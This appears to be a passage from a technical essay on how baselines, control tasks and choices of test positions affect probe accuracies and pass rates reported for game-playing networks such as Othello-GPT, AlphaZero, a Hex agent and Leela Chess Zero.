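| Linear, black/white/empty | 79.6% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.3% | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | – | 99.6% | 98.6% |

The most common label is "empty", so the simplest rule is to guess "empty" for every square. An Othello game starts with four discs and each move adds one, so 60 − k of the 64 squares are empty after k moves. Over moves 1 to 59, the average is 30 empty squares, or 46.9%, so the constant guess is about 47% accurate and has an error rate of about 53%. Li and colleagues give 52.95% in a passage about error rates, but a footnote mistakenly gives the 47% accuracy as the error rate. Garg's chance level of 0.46 agrees with the calculated accuracy. Including the sixtieth move would lower the average to 46.1%, which may explain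 the small difference.

This base rate also depends strongly on the stage of the game. "Empty" is right for 59 of the 64 squares after the first move and for only one after the fifty-ninth. If the two colours are equally common, a rule that uses only the move number, answering "empty" up to move 38 and the same colour every time after that, is about 55% accurate on average.

Nanda and colleagues predicted the most frequent label for each square at each move, based on 60,000 training games, with 61.8% accuracy. Garg fitted a classifier to the same two inputs, the square and the move number, and obtained 0.62. Different papers give baselines of 47% and 61.8%. These figures are consistent because the 47% baseline uses only the overall base rate, while the 61.8% baseline uses a separate base rate for each square and move.

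Li and colleagues also fitted probes to an untrained copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. The linear probes had error rates of 26.7% to 28.9%, depending on the layer, so they were about 71% to 73% accurate. A random network can do this well because it preserves much of its input, and the input shows which squares are empty, since an Othello square never becomes empty again once someone has played on it. A rule that labelled every empty square correctly and flipped a coin for the colour of each disc would have an accuracy of 46.9% + 53.1% / 2, or 73.4%.

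This figure is close to the 75.0% and 74.5% that the linear black/white probe scored on the trained network in the two later studies. That probe may be recovering which squares are empty and almost nothing about the colours. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that empty squares are easy to detect, since a linear probe for empty versus occupied squares was already 98.9% accurate after the first layer's attention step.

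Nanda and colleagues list accuracies of 34% to 37% for a linear probe on a random network, which conflicts with Li and colleagues' result. Always answering "empty" would score 47%, so a probe that had fitted its training data properly should not score so low. The figures may be error rates, which would bring them much closer to Li and colleagues' result, or the probe may have failed to train. Li and colleagues' control seems more reliable because its score agrees with the count of empty squares.

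Garg's strongest rule uses the move number, the square, whether anyone has played there, which player did, and how long ago. It doesn't simulate flips, which are needed to work out an Othello board from a list of moves. A classifier fitted to these inputs can still learn some tendencies, such as that certain squares usually change colour after a while. Its accuracy is 80% for black/white/empty and 81% for mine/theirs/empty, but only about 64% on occupied squares, so a large part of its score comes from the empty squares.

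| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always "empty" | 47% |
| Likeliest label for the square and move number | 62% |
| Exact empty squares, coin flip for the colour | 73% |
| Linear probe on an untrained network (Li and colleagues) | 71–73% |
| Placed discs without flips (Garg) | 80–81% |
| Applying the rules to the full list of moves | 100% |

### Floor and headroom

The floor is the score obtainable from simple inputs alone, without the computation that the probe is meant to detect. Garg defines it for a numerical concept T and a set of simple inputs O as

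floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T).

Var(T | O) is the variation of T that remains when O is fixed, and E averages it over the positions. If O determines T, nothing remains and the floor is 1. If O is unrelated to T, the floor is 0. The ceiling uses the same formula with the full input I in place of O. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

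For labels such as black, white and empty, Garg uses accuracy instead of these r² values. The ceiling in Othello is exactly 1 because the list of moves determines the board. A probe scores below the floor when the activations, as the probe reads them, are less informative than the simple inputs.

| Garg's results with the no-flips floor | Probe | Floor | Share of headroom (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
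| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe gives no evidence that Othello-GPT computes flips, because a classifier without flips scores higher. Garg's comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, since its floor of 0.80 comes from gradient boosting, a more flexible method than a linear probe. With a linear classifier the floor is 0.76, still above the probe's 0.74. Li and colleagues' higher figure of 0.796 is also no better than the 0.80 floor.

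The network may still have the information despite this failure, because it may store colours relative to the player to move. "Black" means "mine" when Black is to move and "theirs" when White is to move. A linear probe adds up weighted activations and can't reverse the meaning of one of them depending on whose turn it is, so a linear probe for black and white would miss most colours stored this way. The mine/theirs probe supports this explanation. Its accuracy of 0.99 is far above the floor of 0.81, so the activations contain the effect of flips in a form a linear probe can read.

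The nonlinear probe's U of 0.45 probably understates what the activations contain. Garg fitted the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the original work used, and describes their accuracies as lower bounds. With Li and colleagues' published accuracy of 98.3% and the same floor, U would be about 0.9. This figure is rough because the two studies used different test games, but it suggests that the 0.45 is due more to the small training set than to the network.

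U also depends on which simple inputs the researcher allows. Garg computed three floors, each with more inputs than the last.

| Simple inputs | Floor, black/white/empty | U of the linear probe | U of the nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Also whether the square was among the last four moves, and its distance from the last move | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
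| Also who first played on the square, and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 |

With only the weakest floor, the linear black/white probe would seem to recover a third of the headroom. A rule that roughly estimated flips would raise the floor above 0.80. Garg therefore recommends choosing the simple inputs before looking at the probe's score and reporting several floors if there is no obvious choice. For mine/theirs labels, the choice of floor makes little difference, since the linear probe's U is 0.96 with the weakest floor and 0.92 with the strongest.

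The floor also depends on the state distribution. The first move of an Othello game flips exactly one disc, so a rule that copies the placed discs and ignores flips is wrong on only one square out of 64. Its accuracy is 98.4%, which leaves 1.6 percentage points of headroom. Later in the game, there are many more flips to detect. Probes would score very well on a test set of early positions, but those scores would be almost no evidence that they detect flips. Garg sampled eight random positions from each of 1,000 random games, so the floor of 0.80 applies to that mixture of stages and to random play. Expert games could have a different floor. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe had an error rate of 9.4% for the model trained on championship games, against 1.7% for the model trained on random games. Without a floor for championship games, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes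 from the network and how much from the boards.

In chess, the raw board is a natural source of simple inputs. A concept such as "the side to move has both bishops" is a function of the board, so the full input determines it and the ceiling is 1. McGrath and colleagues point out that no layer can add information that the input lacks. But information can be present and still hard to use, as when the pixels of an image are scrambled reversibly. A layer can make a concept easier for a simple probe to read, so McGrath and colleagues' control on the raw board is useful. They note that even an untrained network gives the probe many more numbers than the input does. With eight board positions, the input has 7,616 numbers and each layer has 16,384. A small advantage over the input may therefore come from the extra numbers rather than from training, so a probe on the untrained network is a useful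 additional baseline.

A similar baseline changed the interpretation of early layers in MetaOthello, Chawla and colleagues' set of Othello variants. They trained a model on a mixture of standard Othello and NoMidFlip, in which a move flips only the outermost two of the enclosed discs. They then trained probes on the model's layers to estimate the probability of each game given the moves so far. As a baseline, they fitted a probe to a plain encoding of which move occurred at which turn. Probes on layers 1 to 4 did no better than this baseline, while probes on layers 5 to 8 were reliably about 90% accurate. Without the baseline, the early layers' scores might have looked like evidence that those layers already encode which game is in progress.

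### Control tasks

A floor shows what simple inputs can predict, but a flexible probe might also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks for language models in 2019 to address this problem. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. These labels played no part in the network's training, so a high score means that the probe can memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

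Selectivity depends on the base rate too. If a concept is present in half of the positions and the control labels are unlearnable, a perfect probe has a selectivity of 100 − 50 = 50 percentage points. If the concept is present in 1% of the positions and the control labels are equally rare, the control probe can predict "no" every time and be 99% accurate, so the perfect probe's selectivity is only one point. Balancing the data or computing selectivity from AUROC avoids this problem.

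Board games also make it harder to choose a suitable control. A probe can benefit from memorising the labels of words because words recur, but middlegame chess positions almost never recur. McGrath and colleagues used a related control that assigned each position its own random number as the target. Memorising these numbers can't help a probe predict new ones for held-out positions, so this control mainly checks that the scoring procedure doesn't reward a probe for fitting arbitrary targets.

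Attaching labels to something that recurs would be closer to the original idea, but it can make the task too easy. In Othello-GPT, a researcher could assign a random label to each of the 60 possible moves and train the probe to predict the label of the latest move. Each layer has 512 activations, so even a linear probe could probably learn nearly all 60 labels. Selectivity would then be low even though the network does represent the board. A useful control task has to be about as hard for the probe as the real one. Lovering and colleagues' control for Hex, which uses shuffled boards, is another attempt at this.

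The untrained network serves some of the same purpose for Othello-GPT's nonlinear probes. Li and colleagues' probes had error rates of 25.4% to 26.4% on random weights, hardly better than linear ones, but as low as 1.7% on the trained network. If the probe were computing the flips itself, its error rate should have been lower on the random network too. But random weights may scramble the order of the moves too much for the probe to use. The linear mine/theirs result is stronger evidence because a linear probe is too simple to compute the flips.

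### The same problem in scores for predicted moves

Researchers also score Othello models on the moves they predict, and these scores similarly depend on the positions. Even a perfect model has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, when there are ten equally likely legal moves, and its loss is 0 when there is only one legal move. A model can therefore have a higher average loss in one game than in another only because the players have more choices.

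To compare their Othello variants, Chawla and colleagues normalised the score:

α = 1 − D(P ‖ Q) / D(P ‖ U).

P is the true distribution of the next move, Q is the model's prediction, and U gives equal probability to each of the 64 squares and to a pass. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when its two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. A model that matches P scores 1, and one that guesses uniformly scores 0. Confident wrong predictions can score far below 0. All of Chawla and colleagues' models scored between 0.983 and 0.997 on the games they were trained on.

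Uniform guessing over all 65 options is a very low baseline, however. In a position with 30 empty squares and ten legal moves, a model that spread its probability evenly over the empty squares would have an α of 1 − ln 3 / ln 6.5, or 0.41, without representing the colour of any disc. Scores above 0.98 are clearly much better than that, but an α of 0.5 would be only a little better. Chawla and colleagues note that other distributions can replace U, and a distribution over the empty squares would give a higher baseline.

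The normalisation doesn't completely remove the effect of the number of legal moves either. If a model gives 10% of its probability to illegal moves and spreads the rest evenly over the legal ones, α is 0.97 with one legal move, 0.94 with ten and 0.91 with twenty. A test set with many forced moves will therefore give a higher average α than one with many positions that have many legal moves, even if the model makes the same error in both.

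## Probe sets made of constructed boards or human games

Training a probe requires many examples of its concept, and the agent's own games may contain too few. If a concept appears in one position in a thousand, a balanced training set of 50,000 positions requires about 25 million positions of play. Many researchers therefore construct boards that contain the concept or take positions from human games. Either choice also changes which other features appear with the concept, and a probe can use any of those features.

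### Building boards for Hex

Lovering and colleagues built all the boards for their Hex probes. Their agent plays on a 9 × 9 board, and they chose nine concepts, each defined by small templates of pieces and empty cells. They made 2,500 boards per concept:

1. They placed the template on an empty board, in varying positions.
2. They added enemy pieces at random.
3. For the negatives, which are boards without the concept, they matched the positives but moved the template's pieces to random cells.
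4. For a separate "short-term" version of the concept, they joined the template to the player's edges, so that using it wins the game.

They then fitted a linear probe to each layer on about 2,000 boards and tested it on about 500. The positive and negative boards have equal numbers of pieces, so the probe can't succeed by detecting how full the board is, which would correlate with many concepts in real games.

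But scattering the pieces creates other cues. In the basic version, as Lovering and colleagues describe it, the owner of a bridge has only two pieces on the board. A 9 × 9 board has 3,240 pairs of cells, of which 176 form a bridge and another 383 are also at most two steps apart. If the negatives contain no accidental bridges, the two pieces are that close in about one in eight of them. Labeling a board "bridge" whenever the two pieces are at most two steps apart would then be about 94% accurate on a balanced set.

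The same rule would be nearly useless in a real game, where a player usually has many pieces close together. Real games also contain bridges that the opponent has broken by taking one of the two empty cells. These are the hardest negatives, and scattering produces them only by chance. Boards with no bridges are also unusual in real games. Even if ten pieces per side were placed at random, each player would have about 1.5 intact bridges on average, and skilled players make them on purpose.

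### What the shuffled boards control for

As a control, Lovering and colleagues trained a second probe on shuffled boards. They moved the contents of each cell to another cell, using the same random mapping for every board, and kept the original labels. The second probe's accuracy is the baseline for selectivity.

Shuffling preserves two cues that the control probe can use, so selectivity largely subtracts their effect. One is repetition. If half of the 2,500 boards contain a bridge, each of the 176 placements occurs about seven times, so most placements in the test boards also occur in the training boards. The other is any tendency of the template to occupy certain cells, which survives because the mapping always sends those cells to the same new places. Shuffling destroys closeness, since neighbouring pieces usually end up far apart, so selectivity still includes whatever the probe gains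 from the rule about nearby pieces.

The control suits this agent because its network is fully connected. The architecture doesn't encode which cells are neighbours, so with random weights the original and shuffled boards should be about equally easy to classify. High selectivity is therefore evidence that the network learned something about the board's layout during training. A convolutional network such as AlphaZero's chess network combines neighbouring squares by design, so it could show some selectivity before any training.

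Selectivity was high for most short-term concepts and slightly lower for long-term ones, where the template isn't joined to the edges. The exceptions were the two concepts involving ladders, which are runs of forced moves along an edge. In an "escape", a piece further along lets the attacker break through, and in a "bottleneck" the defender holds. The probes detected both easily, but the control probes also did well. Lovering and colleagues suggest that ladders have fewer possible configurations because they lie along the edges.

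A probe might be able to detect a template from the location of its pieces alone. For example, a template might always have four pieces in the two rows next to one edge, which contain 18 of the 81 cells. Four pieces placed at random would all land in those rows only about 0.2% of the time, so a probe could simply count the pieces there. Shuffling moves the 18 cells to 18 other fixed cells, where the control probe can count equally well. The same argument seems to apply to the templates that Lovering and colleagues call "edge", which connect a single piece to an edge, although these are not among the named exceptions.

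The way the boards were built also complicates one of the study's main findings, that the final layers represent short-term concepts best and the middle layers long-term ones. A short-term template belongs to a chain that is about to win. If scattering the template's pieces breaks the chain, a probe can separate the two classes by whether the player is winning, which the network has to compute in its last layers anyway. The short-term and long-term groups also contain different concepts, since Lovering and colleagues report edge and ladder concepts only in the short-term group and dead and captured cells only in the long-term group.

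### The concession about self-play

Lovering and colleagues concede that their boards "may not occur during selfplay" and reply that human games are off-distribution for AlphaZero as well. The reply is correct, but constructed boards and human games differ from self-play in different ways. Human players choose their moves for a purpose, so a bridge in a human game usually has the surroundings that make it useful. The random enemy pieces on constructed boards remove most of those surroundings. A probe fitted to human games may therefore depend too much on surroundings that may never appear in the data used to fit a probe to constructed boards.

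Self-play boards were also a practical option, because the agents were public, the whole study took about 24 hours of computing on GPUs, and a program can search any board for a template. Lovering and colleagues varied the construction and found that only joining the pieces to the edges made a significant difference to the results, but all the variants were still constructed boards.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) built positions by placing the two kings and up to ten more pieces per side on random squares, discarding invalid and finished positions, and looking up each remaining board in the Lichess database of online games. The lookup can show that a board is new, which helps guard against memorised positions. It doesn't measure how unusual the board is, because most middlegame positions from ordinary games are also new.

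*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a more informative design. It uses seven sets of boards that have zero probability under the training distribution, including one board with 15 knights, and two sets of ordinary positions as a baseline. However, some of the unusual boards come from games with pawn promotions and so tend to be late positions. A lower score on those boards could be partly due to the stage of the game.

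### Human games as a fixed probe set

McGrath and colleagues took the positions for their AlphaZero probes from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. For each numerical concept, they used 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for validation and 30,000 for testing. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the positions with and without the concept, which left the rarest concept with about 50,000 training positions, about 25,000 of which contained it.

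They sampled positions rather than games, so one game can contribute to both the training set and the test set. With games of about 80 positions, the archive sample would hold up to 8 million positions, and the training set would include roughly one in 80. About 12% of test positions would then have a training position from the same game within five plies. The overlap is probably larger for a rare concept that lasts many moves, such as an unusual pawn structure, because balancing uses most of the available positives, and many test positions would then have a near-copy in the training set.

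McGrath and colleagues used a fixed set because self-play positions would change during training, which is a sound reason. Early in training, AlphaZero's moves are close to random and it often leaves a queen where the opponent can take it, but later it rarely does. If each checkpoint were scored on its own games, the score for "the side to move can capture the queen" could rise or fall just because the positions had changed.

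But a fixed sample from the final network's self-play would make the checkpoints just as comparable as human games do, and its positions would be much closer to those of the finished agent. Even with a fixed set, human positions resemble the training data of some checkpoints more than others, because the network's training games change from nearly random to very strong. For well-trained networks, McGrath and colleagues found that the scores for threats and material imbalance peaked at an early layer and then fell sharply. They suggest that later layers discard the information or store it in a nonlinear form. That seems plausible, but only probes on self-play positions could show whether the scores fall there too.

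AlphaZero's input includes earlier board positions, so a board taken from a human game comes with a history of human moves, which is a further mismatch even when AlphaZero would reach the same board in its own games.

In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025), captures make up 20.2% of moves in human games, 13.0% in engine games and 13.1% in random ones. Part of the gap between human and engine games may come from game length, since a long quiet ending lowers a game's capture rate. Engine and random games have nearly the same capture rate but are otherwise very different, so a match on one statistic doesn't show that two pools contain similar positions.

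McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe that predicts Stockfish's evaluation from AlphaZero's activations made its largest errors. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position too highly, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. If human games contain more unfinished exchanges than self-play games, this kind of error will be more common in the human test set, and the same probe may have a higher r² on AlphaZero's own positions.

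### Human labels as well as human positions

Human records can also supply the labels. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used 9,524 Go games that volunteers had annotated move by move. The study probed two networks, one trained to imitate human moves and one, ELF OpenGo, trained by reinforcement learning. Some probes predicted patterns that a program could find on the board, and others predicted whether the comment on a position mentioned a given Go term.

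In the two networks, the average AUROC was 0.96 and 0.98 for the patterns, but only 0.68 and 0.70 for the terms. Annotators often leave an obvious threat unmentioned, and sometimes discuss things that did not happen in the game. The label "mentioned" therefore has a different base rate from "present", and a probe that detects every threat correctly would still score poorly against the comments.

The stage of the game could explain some of the best scores. The most predictable terms included "pincer", "joseki" and "fuseki", with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.91. Joseki are standard sequences, usually played in the corners early in the game, and fuseki is the opening, so the number of stones on the board would predict these terms fairly well. Networks encode the stage very clearly. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained linear probes on a small language model and recovered game progression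 with an AUROC of 1.000, both before and after reinforcement learning on the game. The paper also used shuffled labels to check whether the probes could fit arbitrary data. That check can't detect whether probes rely on a cue such as game stage, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the cue.

Tomlin and colleagues' comparison offers some reassurance about using human games. These games should suit the imitation network better than ELF OpenGo, but ELF OpenGo scored slightly higher on most terms, and the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97. If unfamiliar positions lowered ELF OpenGo's scores, the effect was evidently too small to reverse its advantage. The networks also differ in strength, architecture and input, so the comparison doesn't measure the size of that effect.

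### Changing a single move

Contrast sets remove many cues at once by using pairs of examples that are identical except for one detail. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used this method to test whether Othello-GPT's activations show that a move is illegal. They took a game up to some point, added the move actually played, and made copies with an illegal move in its place. Each replacement was illegal because the square was occupied, the move enclosed no enemy discs, or it would have been legal only for the other player.

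Within each item, every class has the same earlier moves, board and move number, so none of these can predict the label, and the classes are balanced at every stage of the game without reweighting. Cao and colleagues also kept all positions from a game in the same split. Their probe for legal versus illegal moves reached 89.0% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.942.

The one remaining cue is the changed move itself. Squares near the centre are usually occupied late in the game, so playing there at move 50 is probably illegal whatever the rest of the board looks like. A classifier that used only the square and the move number would do better than chance, and its score would be the natural baseline for this probe.

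The method's drawback is that half of its inputs are sequences that legal play can't produce and that the model itself rarely produces. When Cao and colleagues had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games, 885 were legal throughout, so a first illegal move occurred roughly once per 500 moves. If the probe's errors were evenly divided between the classes, fewer than 2% of its alarms in such games would be correct. The model's own illegal moves are presumably also more plausible than randomly chosen ones, and so harder to detect.

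The four-way version of the probe, which also had to identify the broken rule, did worst on moves to occupied squares, with an F1 of 64%, although these are the easiest violations to recognise from a list of moves. Unfamiliar inputs might explain this result. Legal games never contain such a move, so nothing in training pushed the network to represent it distinctly.

For other concepts, both members of a pair can be legal. In a second experiment, Cao and colleagues found moves that flip exactly one disc and paired each with another legal move from the same position that does not flip it. A board probe's outputs for that disc showed a large gap between the two continuations, 13.98 logits (a logit is a probe's raw output before conversion to a probability). This is stronger evidence that the activations track flips, because neither input is impossible. Requiring such pairs still selects certain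 positions, since 3,194 of 4,000 suitable moves had an alternative that met the strictest conditions.

### Probe accuracy and playing strength

Even an accurate probe on a good set of positions may be a poor measure of how much a concept matters in play. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, tested this on the neural network in Stockfish 15.1, which they probed with one million positions from human games on Lichess. To measure a concept's importance, they trained a new network without any positions that contained the concept, had the new version play 9,000 games against the regular one, and calculated the loss of playing strength in Elo rating points.

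| Concept removed from training | Elo loss |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one player has a bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one player has a rook pair | 11.7 |
| Only one player has a knight pair | 10.0 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The correlation between probe accuracy and Elo loss was 0.68 to 0.73, depending on the type of probe. With only six concepts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The bishop pair and the knight pair had nearly the same probe accuracy, although losing the bishop pair lowered Elo twice as much. Pálsson and Björnsson also tried to predict each concept's Elo loss from the other five. Predictions based on the best probe's accuracy had an average error of 8.8 points, while guessing the mean of the other five would give 10.2.

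The weak relation is partly due to base rates. An agent loses many Elo points by misjudging a concept if the concept arises often or if each mistake badly hurts its results. Accuracy on a balanced set doesn't reflect how often the concept arises, and no probe measures how much a mistake hurts the agent's results.

Pálsson and Björnsson got much better results when they also probed the networks that had trained without the concept and subtracted that accuracy from the regular network's. This difference correlated with Elo loss at 0.83 to 0.92, and the average prediction error fell to 3.7 points with the best probe. For the less important concepts, probe accuracy hardly changed when the network had never trained on a position containing them. A high score on human positions therefore doesn't show that the network learned the concept from its training games. The probe may be combining simpler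 information, such as piece counts, that any chess network retains.

### Fitting on one source and testing on another

The most direct way to check whether a substitute is adequate is to fit a probe on one source of positions and test it on another. For example, Lomasov and colleagues' probes (2025) lost accuracy on Chess960. Chawla and colleagues (2026) fitted their Othello probes on 100,000 sequences sampled separately from the model's training data, and the DelFlank probe then failed on the rare sequences that are legal in both games.

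*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* applies a probe to positions far from those it was fitted on. For models without a built-in probe, the researchers fitted one on 50,000 games from the model's training set. An attacker then played White against the model, choosing legal moves that made the probe's prediction of the board as wrong as possible. The attack succeeded if the model replied with an illegal move. Against the model trained on 10 million random games to predict the next token, it succeeded in 54.1% of games. Random moves succeeded in 67.3%, and moves chosen to make an illegal reply as likely as possible succeeded in 97.2%. The probe-guided attack did worse than random moves against all twelve models trained on random games.

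The researchers conclude that the board state the probe recovers plays no causal role in most of the models' predictions. But as with the Chess960 probes, the probe may decode the network incorrectly on unfamiliar positions. An attacker who maximises the probe's error will find positions where the probe fails, but the network may still represent the board correctly in them. Fitting a new probe on the attack positions would help distinguish the two explanations.

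The same reasoning applies to human games and self-play. The invented accuracies below come from two probes for one concept, with balanced test sets.

| Probe fitted on | Tested on human games | Tested on self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 95% | 75% |
| Self-play | 78% | 94% |

Here the concept is easy to read in both kinds of position, but each probe has learned a rule that works mainly on its own source. A researcher who saw only the first row might conclude that the network represents the concept poorly in its own games. If the self-play probe also scored 75% on self-play, the concept would be harder for a linear probe to read there. Each source also needs its own floor, because the 94% could come from a simple cue that is common in self-play and rare in human games.

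## Tactical tests and what a pass rate measures

Like a probe's score, a pass rate is an average over the positions used. With q(s) for the share of the test that position s makes up, and r(s) again 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure,

pass rate = Σ q(s) r(s).

In a test of 100 positions, each position has q(s) = 1/100. A position that arises in every tenth game counts as much as one that arises once in a million games, and a mistake that throws away a win counts as much as a harmless one. The cost of a weakness in play depends on both of these differences:

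cost per game = Σ n(s) ℓ(s).

Here n(s) is the average number of times per game that the agent moves in position s, which equals the position's share of the play distribution multiplied by the number of moves the agent makes per game. The value lost, ℓ(s), is the best expected result available to the agent in s minus the best available after the move it chooses, counting a win as 1 point and a draw as ½. Over all positions, the sum equals the gap between the agent's average score and a perfect player's score against the same opponent, because each mistake lowers the best available result and these reductions add up over the game. For a single weakness, the sum includes only the positions where that weakness matters.

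The two measures can diverge widely, as two invented agents illustrate. The first nearly always fails a test in which the only winning move is to promote a pawn to a knight, because it promotes to a queen instead. The second fails only ten positions in a broad test of rook endgames, but in all ten it is a pawn up with its rook stuck in front of the pawn, which happens often in its games.

| | Knight promotions | Rook endgames |
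|---|---|---|
| Positions in the test | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pass rate | 10% | 99% |
| Games in which the weak spot arises | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Failure rate when it arises | 90% | 100% |
| Points lost per failure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost per game | 0.0000225 | 0.1 |

The first agent loses about one point in 44,000 games, while the second loses one point in every ten games. The second agent's losses are enough to lower its score in an even match from 50% to 40%, a drop of about 70 Elo points. Most tactical tests measure only the failure rate, and only on the test's positions, which may be easier or harder than those in the agent's games.

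### Forced boards in Hex

Lovering and colleagues' Hex tests, with 100 constructed boards per concept, also fix the value lost by failing. Seven of the nine concepts are positive patterns, such as the bridge, which favour the player who owns them. The boards for these seven are forced, meaning that the agent wins if it plays the expected replies and loses otherwise.

Every failure on a forced board loses a full point, so the pass rate equals the agent's average score on these boards. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven concepts to win. The tests don't measure n(s), how often such boards arise in the agent's games.

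In all seven tests both players are about to connect, so an agent that only interrupts the opponent's chain might pass. Lovering and colleagues reply that pass rates differed somewhat between concepts, so the particular concept must matter. But some patterns give the opponent more ways to attack than others, so pass rates would probably also differ for an agent that only blocked. The ambiguity is hard to remove in Hex because exactly one player can connect, so a move that completes a chain always blocks the opponent too. High pass rates on these seven tests are therefore weaker evidence than high pass rates on seven independent tests would be.

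The other two concepts are dead cells and captured cells, which a player should leave empty. A captured cell effectively belongs to one player already, because that player can respond to an opponent's piece there with a move that makes the piece useless. Lovering and colleagues report that when the trained agent played these boards out against itself, it still made useless moves in 25% of the tests for dead and captured cells combined.

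Without a baseline, it is hard to judge whether a 25% failure rate is high. If 50 cells are empty and the game lasts 20 more moves, players moving at random would fill any given cell in 20/50, or 40%, of games. A 25% failure rate over 20 moves is about 1.4% per move, and the agent has more chances to fail on boards where the game continues for longer.

### Missing concept or settled result

An agent might fill a dead cell because it doesn't recognise the cell as dead, or because the result is already settled and any move will do. AlphaZero's training rewards only the result, so a win in 40 moves is worth as much as a win in 20. Lovering and colleagues describe a board on which one move wins at once and another wins a turn later. In most of 100 runs, the agent's search favoured the slower move. From another position, where nearly every move was valued close to a certain win, the agent took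 more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations.

They offer a similar explanation for a move that AlphaGo played late in its second game against the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators called the move "slack", but AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, not its margin. MoHex, an older Hex program, doesn't waste moves this way because its programmers added a rule that completes a winning connection.

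Indifference also explains why Lovering and colleagues used forced boards. When they left out the opponent's chain, pass rates on the positive concepts fell, probably because the agent could take a longer route and still win. A wasted move in a won position has ℓ(s) = 0. So does any move by the losing side against a perfect opponent, since every move then loses. All the failures behind the 25% could therefore have had no effect on the agent's results.

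The probes, however, detected dead and captured cells less well than most other concepts, which is some evidence that the network represents these cells poorly. Both explanations may be true. If filling a dead cell rarely changes a result, training does little to make the network represent dead cells at all.

A move to a dead cell amounts to passing the turn, so a better test would use positions that a player wins only because it is their turn. Filling a dead cell there loses the game. Researchers could find such positions with MoHex, which can play perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, according to Lovering and colleagues. An agent that fills dead cells elsewhere only because its choice of move doesn't affect the result would stop doing so in these positions, so an agent that continues either lacks the concept of a dead cell or fails to use it.

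### The look-ahead puzzles for Leela Chess Zero

A test can also select positions by how other networks perform on them. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine that volunteers train using AlphaZero's methods. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether its network represents future moves even without a search. They wanted positions that simple rules of thumb wouldn't solve, so they filtered puzzles from Lichess in four steps:

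1. They took 900,000 puzzles whose solutions have at least three moves, counting each player's moves separately. Only one first move wins.
2. They discarded a puzzle if a small network, with 390,000 parameters against Leela's 109 million, gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%.
3. They discarded it if Leela gave any of the solver's moves a probability below 50%.
4. They discarded it if the small network gave the opponent's reply a probability below 50%, so that the reply was easy to predict.

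About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could intervene on one square at a time. They used a method called activation patching. They made a small change to the board that spoiled the solution, ran the network on the changed board, and copied one square's activations into the run on the original board. If patching a square makes the correct move less likely, that square's activations contained information the network needed.

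In layer 10, patching the square where the solver's second move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the changed square and the target of the first move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A probe predicted where the solver's second move would land with 92% accuracy, against 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

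These results are strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves in some positions. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary games, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that they do. Steps 3 and 4 also make the probe's task easier, because ordinary positions often have several good moves and several reasonable replies. The solver's second move isn't fixed in those positions, so even a probe that read the network perfectly might not reach 92%.

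The filter also changed the mix of puzzles. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% in the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Patching had stronger effects in these puzzles than in the others. If, for example, it lowered the log odds by 2.0 in puzzles of this type and by 1.3 in the rest, the average reduction would be 1.88 at a share of 83% but 1.63 at 47%. Even the 1.63 average would describe only puzzles that passed the filter.

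Puzzle positions are uncommon in play. According to *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), Lichess's puzzles come from 300 million analysed games, and the collection had 4.4 million puzzles in December 2024. That is about one puzzle per 68 games, or one per 5,500 positions if a game has 80 positions. If 2.5% of the puzzles passed Jenner and colleagues' filter, about one position in 220,000 would qualify. This is a lower limit for how often such positions arise, because the puzzle selection skips many suitable positions. The puzzles also come from human games and usually start just after a mistake, and a strong engine seldom makes mistakes when playing itself.

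### What later work on the puzzles found

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated the analysis separately for different types of puzzle and found that the results depended heavily on the type. The most important attention head in the original study, a component that passes information between squares, mattered most when the opponent recaptured on the first move's destination square and the solver then moved elsewhere. When all three moves went to different squares, patching any single attention head had little effect. The original study's central mechanism therefore applies mainly to the type of position that the filter had made more common.

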